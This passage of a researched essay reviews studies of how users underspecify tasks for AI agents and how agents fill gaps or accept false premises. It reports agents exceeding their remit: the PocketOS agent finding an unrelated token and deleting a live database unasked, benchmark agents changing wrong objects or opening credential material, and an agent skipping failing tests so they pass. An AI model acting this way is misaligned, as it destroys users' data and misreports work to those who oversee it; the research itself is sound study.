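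The students wrote their prompts for code-davinci-002, which was current in early 2023. The prompts were still difficult for Llama 3.1 a year later, but a 2026 model would probably round a grocery bill without being told to. Better models reduce the number of facts that people have to state, but people still need to recognise the remaining ones, which tend to be unusual facts that a model cannot infer.

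### Patients with the facts in front of them

Medical advice is a harder test because most people who seek it don't know which symptoms matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

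Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone picked the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. Participants using them picked it less than 44.2 per cent of the time, which was no better than the control group.

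Part of the loss occurred because participants gave the models incomplete information. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with a gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

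These participants had the scenario on the screen, but it included irrelevant details, and they had to choose what to pass on. Two people with the headache scenario described terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues use the pair to show how inconsistently models respond to similar messages. But sudden onset is a warning sign of the bleeding around the brain that the doctors had in mind, so the second person had left out the most telling fact. Both explanations may be right, because a more careful model would have asked how the pain began.

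The rest of the loss occurred when participants used the models' replies. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7 per cent were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have relied on how human or confident the model sounded. Another deliberately withheld information and used it to check the model's suggestions. This is a sensible way to test an adviser, but it also makes the advice worse.

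The loss on the way back was larger than the first loss, at more than 30 percentage points compared with about 26. An agent that acts on its own diagnosis avoids some of this second loss because the user doesn't have to pick the right diagnosis from a list, but that doesn't protect it against the first. A user who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one will also have trouble judging finished work.

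The participants in this experiment were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully, or less coherently. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are also old. They say it is unclear whether gains in newer models would carry over to real users. No replication with live users and 2026 models appears to have been published.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients in July 2026. One patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection. In nine of the twelve combinations of patient and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three replies to the vomiting patient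 asked about chronic illness or regular medication. Instructing the models to ask the most important questions first stopped the premature advice in all twelve cases, but only one model then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. With only four scripts, each run once per condition, the test shows that newer models can still miss a decisive fact but can't establish how often they do. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five recent models on messages in the style of real patients, also without live users.

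### Wrong ideas about the agent

In a chat, the user at least reads each answer before acting on it. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, use an agent for the first time. Working with either Manus, a general-purpose agent, or OpenAI's Operator, each participant thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers deliberately chose easy tasks, and participants could generally complete them, so the study is better evidence of what people misunderstand than of how often those misunderstandings make a task fail.

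Many participants did not know what the agents could do or how much detail to give them. Some thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so they described only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others put everything they could think of in the first message. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling". One participant had expected to supply source material for the slides and was delighted when the agent did the research itself. When Operator asked participants to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought it wanted them to make the slides.

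People also overestimated what the agent knew about them. One participant asked for slides about bats and received photographs with hardly any text. "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," the participant complained, though the agent had no information to the contrary. Another noticed that the agent had chosen accommodation without asking whether they wanted one bed or two. A third explained that a needed fact may be obvious to a person but not to the AI, so "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

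Shome and colleagues argue that such gaps do more harm with an agent than with a chatbot, though they did not compare the two. A poor prompt to a chatbot may mean sending one more message, but the same prompt can set an agent off on a long series of actions, some of them irreversible, before the user sees that anything is wrong. In their study, 14 of the 31 participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator often froze without a message, and many of its users did not realise that it had failed.

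### How much knowledge of the field helps

These experiments did not compare novices with experts on the same jobs. The best evidence on how the two groups differ comes from records of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the task's domain, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew more.

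A user can know the domain without knowing how to program. Anthropic reports that on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. In a typical session, the user made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. If that division holds more widely, an agent can make up for a user's ignorance of programming more easily than for ignorance of donor records, because the user still makes the decisions that depend on knowing about donors.

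Anthropic counts a session as successful if the person accomplished what they set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests. The volunteer with the donor list set out to merge duplicates, so a session that merged them all would count as a success. The measure can therefore miss false premises and wrong framing, and experts' true advantage may be larger than measured. Experts also bring different tasks from novices, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from their knowledge.

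Practice with the tool also seems to help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reported on an earlier Anthropic analysis of more than a million conversations, which found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10 per cent higher success rate. Differences in task, country and model did not explain the gap, but some of it may arise because people with poor early results stopped using Claude before reaching six months.

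### Five mistakes

These studies and Kimball's consulting cases suggest five mistakes that people make when they do not know the field. Good numbers exist only for the first, which is leaving out a decisive fact. The person often has the fact but doesn't know that it matters. This was true of the participant who did not mention how suddenly the headache began, and of Kimball's client who did not mention that his two correlations shared a variable.

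People also ask for a remedy instead of describing the problem. Kimball's engineer asked for a method of handling restricted samples, and the volunteer asked for a merge. The participants who gave an agent only the first step made a milder version of this mistake. They worked out a procedure and described part of it instead of the result they wanted. The experiments provide little evidence of how common this mistake is because the researchers set the problems, and a student with total_bill on the screen cannot ask for the wrong program the way a small shopkeeper might.

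A third mistake is to state a guess as a fact, as the volunteer did with "same name means same person". Even a tentative guess can have a similar effect. In Hua and colleagues' study, a vomiting patient wrote "maybe food poisning", and all three models gave home-care advice framed around food poisoning or dehydration. When a patient opened with "chest hurt" and offered no harmless explanation, all three began with emergency warnings, though chest pain is also more alarming than vomiting. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the model to the idea they already had.

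Novices often do not know which limits exist. Some limits come from the field, like the charity's duty to keep records for receipts, and others come from the agent, such as when it will stop and what it cannot reach. The new users in Shome and colleagues' study knew little about the agent's limits. It is harder to find out how often people miss a field's limits, because somebody who knows the field has to examine each request.

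Finally, novices often cannot tell whether they have succeeded. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) gave 16 people tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with help from two assistants built on GPT-4. One assistant could draw on the software's documentation and gave more accurate and relevant answers, but the participants did not notice the difference. They often followed instructions to the letter even when the instructions were wrong, and many failed to finish their tasks.

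The lack of a test makes the other four mistakes harder to correct. The student who forgot rounding found out because the platform ran the code and displayed the failure. Nguyen and colleagues built in this automatic check because beginners who have to judge code themselves may accept a wrong program and move on. They concluded that the task must be very challenging for true novices, who have less training than these students and no such check. The volunteer had no example of a correct donor total to compare with the agent's results.

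### Can a simulated novice replace a real one?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, a paper of March 2026 by Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, shows how they can simulate different levels of expertise. The instructions for the simulated user combine two parts:

u = f(p, i)

Here i is the task, such as changing a particular airline booking, and p is the persona, either an expert or a non-expert. The function f combines them and adds general rules for playing a user. The researchers keep i fixed and change only p, so any consistent difference in the agent's performance comes from the persona. Real experts and novices, by contrast, usually bring different tasks.

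GPT-4.1 played the users, and another copy judged how many of each task's subgoals the agent achieved. On a set of easy airline tasks, an agent built on GPT-4.1 achieved an average of 95 per cent of the subgoals with the simulated expert and 82 per cent with the simulated non-expert. The smaller model Mistral NeMo achieved 87 and 49 per cent. GPT-5 scored 92 per cent with both, and GPT-4o did slightly better with the non-expert. All the agents made slower progress with the non-expert.

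Keeping i fixed makes the comparison clean, but it also gives the simulated novice the same correct facts and goal as the simulated expert. The novice can explain the task badly or bit by bit, but can misunderstand it only if the task itself contains the misunderstanding. The method therefore mainly captures the first of the five mistakes, often in a mild form, because the user may supply a missing fact a few messages later.

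Bean and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones. They repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, telling it that it had no medical knowledge and should use lay language. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people using the same models. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

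A simulation that consistently overestimated how well people would do could still be useful if the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for real people. Bean and colleagues found only a weak relationship between simulated and real difficulty for choosing an action. They found none for naming conditions, so a developer could not have used the simulation to predict which scenarios real users would find hard.

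The same problem appears with agents and newer models. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite and volunteered more information. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated user would often give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some features improved, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

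Simulated users can make agents look better or worse than they are, so developers cannot correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on tasks from an online shop. The simulations overestimated the agent on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

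A developer could answer some of these objections by giving the simulated user a specific false belief. A simulated volunteer who insists that "same name means same person" could test a thousand versions of an agent, and every version would face the same mistake. This is a good use of simulation, and Zhou and colleagues also recommend it for broad comparisons, with people repeating a smaller set of tasks. But the developer has to know about a mistake before writing it into the instructions. By following what real students did, Lucchetti and colleagues learned that beginners reword their descriptions when the descriptions are actually missing a fact. The students themselves had blamed their wording.

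## What does an agent do with what the description leaves out?

Language models often fill in requirements the user forgot to state, such as rounding a grocery bill. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often. They compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One requirement for travel advice, for example, was to mention visas. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements, gave the prompts to three models and checked the outputs against all 20.

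In 41.1 per cent of combinations of a model, a prompt and a requirement, the model met the requirement in more than 98 per cent of its outputs even though the prompt did not state it. In those cases, a developer could have left the requirement out with almost no loss. The overall share of outputs that met unstated requirements was higher than 41.1 per cent. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 per cent.

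The models were best at supplying what nearly everybody wants. They met 70.7 per cent of unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9 per cent of conditional requirements, which apply only in some cases. A visa reminder is conditional because people who holiday in their own country don't need one. The charity's need to keep its original rows for receipts is also conditional.

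Models also meet unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Results also varied when the rest of the prompt changed, more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An agent definition that works now may therefore fail after a model update, even if nobody has edited it.

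Stating every requirement did not reliably solve the problem. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time. With 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but GPT-4o also missed some, such as using analogies and examples, that did not obviously conflict with any other. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long lists better.

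Even developers are poor judges of what a prompt needs to include. The models reliably met 65.2 per cent of the requirements that came from developers' own prompts, even when the test prompts omitted them.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

Yang and colleagues mostly tested written answers, whereas Huang and colleagues' AM-BENCH tested agents that act. Its 48 tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, include counting the lines in a file, scheduling a meeting and setting permissions on a folder. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In the complete version of the file task, the agent must give the number of lines as a single integer. When the goal is ambiguous, it must give "a suitable summary" of the file, and when the goal is missing, it gets the file's location but no instruction about what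 to produce.

Huang and colleagues ran five models, two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses. With three attempts at every version of every task, this came to 20,160 runs. They scored each run in three ways:

- Completion means that the agent produced the required result and took the required steps.
- Compliance means that it broke none of the task's constraints.
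- Success means both.

All seven versions were graded against the full one. Agents could ask questions, but nobody answered them. Each run lasted at most five minutes. The table gives the results as percentages of runs, and its last column is an estimate of how often agents would have succeeded if someone had answered their questions.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with answers |
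|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the description left out the goal, agents rarely finished the task but did little harm. They finished as often without the constraints as with full information, but every finished run broke a rule. Gaps in the context mainly made agents search. They used about 66,600 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run than with full information, and still succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

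The zero in the last row partly results from the study's design, because Huang and colleagues graded agents on constraints that nobody had given them. The full version of the meeting task forbids tools that expose credentials or protected profiles, and the descriptions of those tools warn that they do. The version without constraints drops both the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". It also describes one of the forbidden tools as a way to get "the complete validation packet for this task". An agent that opened the packet therefore failed the test for following the request. The design also partly explains the low completion rate without a goal, since nobody could have known that the user wanted a line count.

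The last row therefore shows how easily a missing constraint can go unnoticed, not how reckless the agents were. A user who checked only whether the jobs were finished would have seen a completion rate of 77.5 per cent instead of 77.0 per cent, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem. In the first row, where the task stated the constraints, the same agents stayed within them in 98.7 per cent of runs, so they did not habitually ignore rules.

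The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test of judgment. In the meeting task, it still forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions present the protected profile and the packet as useful for the final submission, so agents had some reason both to stop and to continue. Across all tasks, agents complied with ambiguous constraints in 46.6 per cent of runs.

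The volunteer's silence about receipts is a missing constraint of this kind, and nothing in the finished list would reveal it.

### Agents ask when they are stuck

To estimate what questions could have recovered, Huang and colleagues adjusted the score of every run in which the agent asked for information:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question during the run and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the full version of the same task. For example, if an agent asked a question and then failed, but succeeded in two of its three runs with full information, the failure counts as two-thirds of a success.

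The estimate is generous because it assumes that the answer supplies everything the description left out, and it does not count violations that occurred before the question. A real user, like the volunteer with the receipts, may not know the answer.

Even so, questions would have made almost none of the runs with missing constraints succeed. The success rate rises from 0 to 3.2 per cent for these runs, versus 12.5 to 36.6 per cent for those with missing goals. If the runs with questions were otherwise typical, these gains imply that agents asked in roughly a third of the runs without a goal but in only about one in 25 of those without constraints. An agent without a goal cannot proceed, so it has an obvious question to ask the user, whereas an agent that lacks a constraint can keep working without asking.

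How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. When tasks were incomplete, agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6 per cent of runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5 and 10.7 per cent.

A model's performance with complete descriptions was also a poor guide to its performance with incomplete ones. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full information but the two lowest average rates across the six incomplete versions. Most published benchmarks give agents complete tasks, so a novice who picks a model from their rankings may choose the wrong one.

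### Guessing which object the user meant

AM-BENCH removes one kind of information at a time, while Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gradually widened the gaps in the task descriptions in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks from operations work, the upkeep of software and the systems it runs on. The tasks include deleting an old branch (a parallel copy of a program's code) and silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented accident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

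Ji and colleagues varied the instruction along three axes and kept everything else the same:

- Intent has four levels, from a plainly stated action to a vague one.
- Target also has four levels. The clearest names a single object in full, and the vaguest uses a phrase like "the old one" that fits several.
- Reach, which they call blast radius, has two levels. The action affects either a contained test system or a shared live one.

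This gave 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions altogether. A program then compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

Agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, across the five combinations of model and harness. The abstract's figure of 55.8 to 67.8 per cent is higher because it covers only the runs in which the agent acted, according to the body of the paper.

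Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4 in the harness OpenCode each crossed a boundary in about 56 per cent of the runs in which they acted. But DeepSeek acted in 83 per cent of its runs and Haiku in about 48 per cent, so DeepSeek committed far more violations overall. It also had the most safe successes, at 36.8 per cent of all runs.

Agents did worst when the instruction was vague about which object to act on. When it named the object in full, 67.9 per cent of the actions were safe and correct, compared with 8.6 per cent when the reference was vaguest. With the vaguest reference, the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1 per cent of the runs in which it acted. According to Ji and colleagues, the agents typically inferred a plausible object from what they found in the system and went ahead without confirming it. Vagueness about the user's intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe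 and correct actions from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. An agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what the user wants done with it.

Agents acted almost as often when the instruction described a system as shared or live (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it described the system as contained (65.5 per cent). Part of the reason may be that only the wording changed, so agents that inspected the system would have found the same objects either way. Still, a careful human operator would probably slow down after reading that a deletion would affect a live system.

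When agents did stop, they hardly ever refused outright. Some asked a question, and others ended with a plan or a dry run. Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the potential damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives the agent something definite to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas a dangerous action with a clear target does not. Similarly, missing constraints prompted few questions in AM-BENCH.

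Both the model and the harness affected how often agents asked questions. DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7 per cent of runs and Haiku in around 40 per cent. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking one.

The violation rates are limited evidence about agents in use at the end of 2026, for three reasons. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, older models. Ji and colleagues turned off all permission requests, which many users leave on. Vague wording also cannot account for every violation, because agents went beyond what the task required in 31.4 per cent of their actions even when the instruction named the target in full.

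### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the command. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its most recent backups.

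A Railway employee confirmed the main points. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the command went through an old route that carried out deletions immediately, while the same action on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and added the same delay to the old route. The two accounts differ about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, did not know it could delete data, and wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer them, but the choice was not obvious when creating a token.

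Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case in which the instruction failed to enforce the intended scope. Crane says he had configured explicit safety rules for the project, which makes this reading harder to accept. One rule that the agent later quoted forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, but anyone who understood its purpose would have applied it to a database too.

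The main fault lay in the execution, since the database would have survived if the agent had done only what the task asked for. But Crane did not know what the token could access, so neither the task nor the rules included this information, and the omission made the consequences much worse. Although he runs a software company, he was in the same position with Railway's permissions as the volunteer was with her receipts.

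When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the events, but a model composes such explanations afterwards from the record in its context, so this one is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

### One question, many answers

Agents also have to fill gaps in descriptions that an expert would consider good. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. Each agent independently tested the same six hypotheses about whether market quality had changed. The results varied considerably across agents, partly because they chose different measures. For example, an analyst could measure the cost of trading by the gap between quoted buying and selling prices or by the prices people actually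 paid.

A nonstandard error describes how much results vary between analysts who have the same sample and the same question, whereas a standard error describes how much a result would vary if the researcher drew another sample. Human and AI analysts both produce nonstandard errors. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, had AI models repeat an experiment that 164 human teams had already carried out, and found that the AI and human results had different distributions.

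A user who runs one agent once may not realise that another run would have given a different answer. A finance professor would check which measure the agent had chosen and ask about it, but a novice is less likely to know that there was a choice.

AM-BENCH reports similar variation within a single system. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9 per cent of incomplete tasks, but in all three on only 11.0 per cent. An agent that gets the volunteer's totals right today by choosing the tax year may not choose it next November.

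### Acting with no description at all

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, went further and removed the whole task description. They paused agents partway through jobs in three simulated environments (a household, a science laboratory and an online shop), replaced the description with "xxxx" and left everything else in place, including the record of earlier actions. The instructions explicitly allowed the agents to ask a question instead of acting.

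All five models still acted in some situations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of them, took an action in 81.3 per cent of its responses in the household, 36.7 per cent in the laboratory and 94.6 per cent in the shop. It was more likely to act when its surroundings made the next step obvious, as when an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf. In household situations of this kind, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent when the next step was still open.

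Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because earlier actions carry information about the goal. A person who lost their written instructions halfway through a job might also infer the rest from what they had already done. But an agent carrying a book to a shelf might have been asked to put it on the desk beside the shelf. In the shop, an agent that has selected a size and colour can press "buy" without knowing whether the customer wanted that product, and a purchase is harder to reverse than a misplaced book.

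Liu and colleagues also looked for a cause in training. They fine-tuned seven openly available models on recorded examples of agents at work and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. As training progressed, attention to the task description fell and attention to the current surroundings rose. Because attention is an imperfect sign of what a model uses, they also tested behaviour by swapping in a different task that made the recorded action wrong. In most settings, the models repeated that action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

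Their explanation is that recorded examples are often predictable from the surroundings alone. If every agent in the training data that walks to a shelf with a book puts it there, a model can learn to predict the next action without using the task. The researchers trained small models on narrow environments, so the results do not show that the same process explains GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. They do suggest a reason why an agent can act on its surroundings instead of on information in the description.

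### What users notice

Experiments can show what agents do with gaps that researchers create. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) instead examines complaints from ordinary use. It draws on 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model identified 6,623 accounts of an agent departing from what its user expected, in 4,367 of the posts.

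In many complaints, the agent ignored instructions (13.0 per cent) or departed from an agreed plan (11.5 per cent), and the description was not obviously at fault. Other complaints involved gaps in the description. The agent did work outside the task in 7.5 per cent of complaints and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2 per cent. Only 1.2 per cent concerned agents that asked too many questions. In one account, a user wanted failing tests to pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

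These percentages do not show how common each failure is, because people post about what annoys them and what they notice. Mittal and colleagues checked this with 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of failures and reported which ones they had experienced. The ranking from Reddit had essentially no correlation with the users' experience. Only about half of the users could describe a specific failure when asked to recall one unaided.

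The users also rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. People who had never experienced a particular failure rated it harder to notice than people who had. Nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering. Novices have experienced fewer failures and would probably notice even fewer, so harm from missing constraints may be more common than any collection of complaints suggests.

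### Literal-minded or conventional?

Current agents do things that their task descriptions don't mention, unlike Yudkowsky's wish-granting device, which satisfies the words of the wish and does nothing else. They add summaries and warnings that nobody requested, and the PocketOS agent deleted a volume although its task did not mention deletion. When given "xxxx", which contains no instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol still usually carried on in two of the three environments.

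The results for missing constraints look more literal, since the agents used tools that the description did not forbid. But they fit ordinary practice equally well, because most people would open a packet that someone has labelled as material for the task. AM-BENCH cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Overall, it is more accurate to say that agents fill gaps with typical defaults. This explains why models reliably supply a sensible format but often miss requirements that apply only in special circumstances. However, a default can come from whatever the agent finds nearby as well as from general practice, and it can change between runs or after an update.

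An agent that fills gaps with typical defaults gets the obvious things right and makes mistakes where the case is unusual. A novice would find these mistakes harder to spot than the absurd ones made by an agent that takes the description literally. The volunteer could best protect herself by telling the agent how her charity differs from others, but she would first need to know the differences herself.

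## What does an agent do when the description says something false?

A false premise in a task description is harder to notice than a gap, because it already answers the question that a gap might prompt the agent to ask. When the volunteer writes that "same name means same person", the agent has no obvious reason to ask her how to recognise a duplicate donor. People accept each other's premises in much the same way, and philosophers of language have explained when and why they do.

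### How listeners take on a premise

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. "Merge the duplicate donors" presupposes that the list contains duplicate donors, and so does "Don't merge the duplicate donors yet". Linguists test for presuppositions by adding "not" to a sentence, which reverses the claim or order but usually leaves the presuppositions unchanged.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described conversation as drawing on a common ground, the information that the speakers treat as shared. Speakers often presuppose things that are not yet part of it. In one of his examples, a man turns down lunch with someone he has just met, saying he has to pick up his sister. The other person didn't know he had a sister, but adds this to the common ground and carries on. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) calls this accommodation. The hearer supplies the missing premise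 "provided that nobody objects".

Accommodation saves a lot of time, and it is usually safe because speakers know whether what they presuppose is true, such as whether they have a sister. It is less safe when the speaker has never checked. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) applies Lewis's condition, that nobody objects, to agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which presupposes that there is only one. If the agent's search finds two, the agent has a reason to object, and only the agent can do so because the user doesn't see the search result.

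### A standard for when an agent may act

Zhao and colleagues turn this idea into a test of whether an action is licensed. Let Π(u) be the set of claims that an instruction u relies on, whether the user states them or takes them for granted. Let σ be the set of all situations that could have produced what the agent has observed so far. A claim φ is also a set of situations, namely those in which it is true. If every situation in σ is also in φ, the evidence shows that the claim is true. If none is, the evidence refutes it. Otherwise the claim is open. An action a is then licensed when, for every claim φ in Π(u),

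σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D.

Q contains the claims that the agent has told the user are doubtful. V contains the claims in Q that the user then resolved in favour of the action, or despite which the user explicitly authorised it. D contains the claims that the agent told the user about while the action could still be undone. Each premise must be settled by the evidence, resolved by the user, or disclosed in time.

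The standard is the same no matter how likely a premise is to be true. Inverse reward design would let an agent act on a premise that is very probably right, but under this standard the agent has to look or ask even if a second Sophia Silva is a remote possibility. This makes the standard easy to apply, though following it sometimes takes a lot of work.

The agent can test the rule about names by opening the records in the donor list. The two Anna Kowalskas have different addresses. One woman might have moved house, so the addresses may not refute the claim that they are the same person, but they don't establish it either. The agent could ask the volunteer whether both records belong to the same woman, or merge them in a working copy and tell the volunteer, who could still separate them. It could not send the emails on the same basis, because nobody can recall a wrong total once a donor has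 read it.

The example also shows two limits of the standard. First, if the agent asks about the Kowalskas and the volunteer simply repeats that the same name means the same person, she has settled the claim in favour of the merge, so the standard permits it even though it is still wrong. Second, the definition starts from a list of the claims behind an instruction but gives no method for compiling it. The agent can easily list the rule about names because the volunteer wrote it down, but it would list her assumption that nobody needs the original rows only if it already suspected that somebody might.

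### When both possibilities look the same

Even a careful agent cannot detect some false premises without asking a question. Suppose the volunteer's agent can see only names and gifts, not addresses. Two records for Anna Kowalska could belong to one woman or to two women who share the name. Every lookup returns the same rows in either case.

The agent chooses its first lookup from the task description, which is the same in both worlds. It then sees the same result, so it has the same basis for choosing its next step, and so on. By induction, each sequence of steps is equally probable in both worlds. If π is the agent's way of choosing its steps, and α is the probability that it acts before asking anything, then for worlds w and w′

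α_w(π) = α_w′(π).

An agent that merges the records nine times out of ten when there is one Anna will therefore also merge them nine times out of ten when there are two. An agent cautious enough to merge two strangers' records only one time in ten will leave nine out of ten true duplicates unmerged. Zhao and colleagues prove that when the two worlds look slightly different to the agent, its probabilities of merging the records in each can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of transcripts. This distance is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of transcripts.

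A second proposition covers added safeguards, such as an instruction in the prompt to be careful or a program that reviews the agent's tool calls. If the two worlds look identical, a safeguard reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount in both. It can make the agent more cautious, but it doesn't help the agent tell the worlds apart. For that, the agent must ask the user a question or use a tool that reveals something new, such as the addresses.

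### A second record, listed, counted or hidden

To test what agents do, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva's flight. Each names a record in a small data store. The agent can search the store, open a record, and carry out one irreversible action. Its standing instructions give only its role, such as travel assistant. The researchers varied whether a second record matched and how much the search revealed about it.

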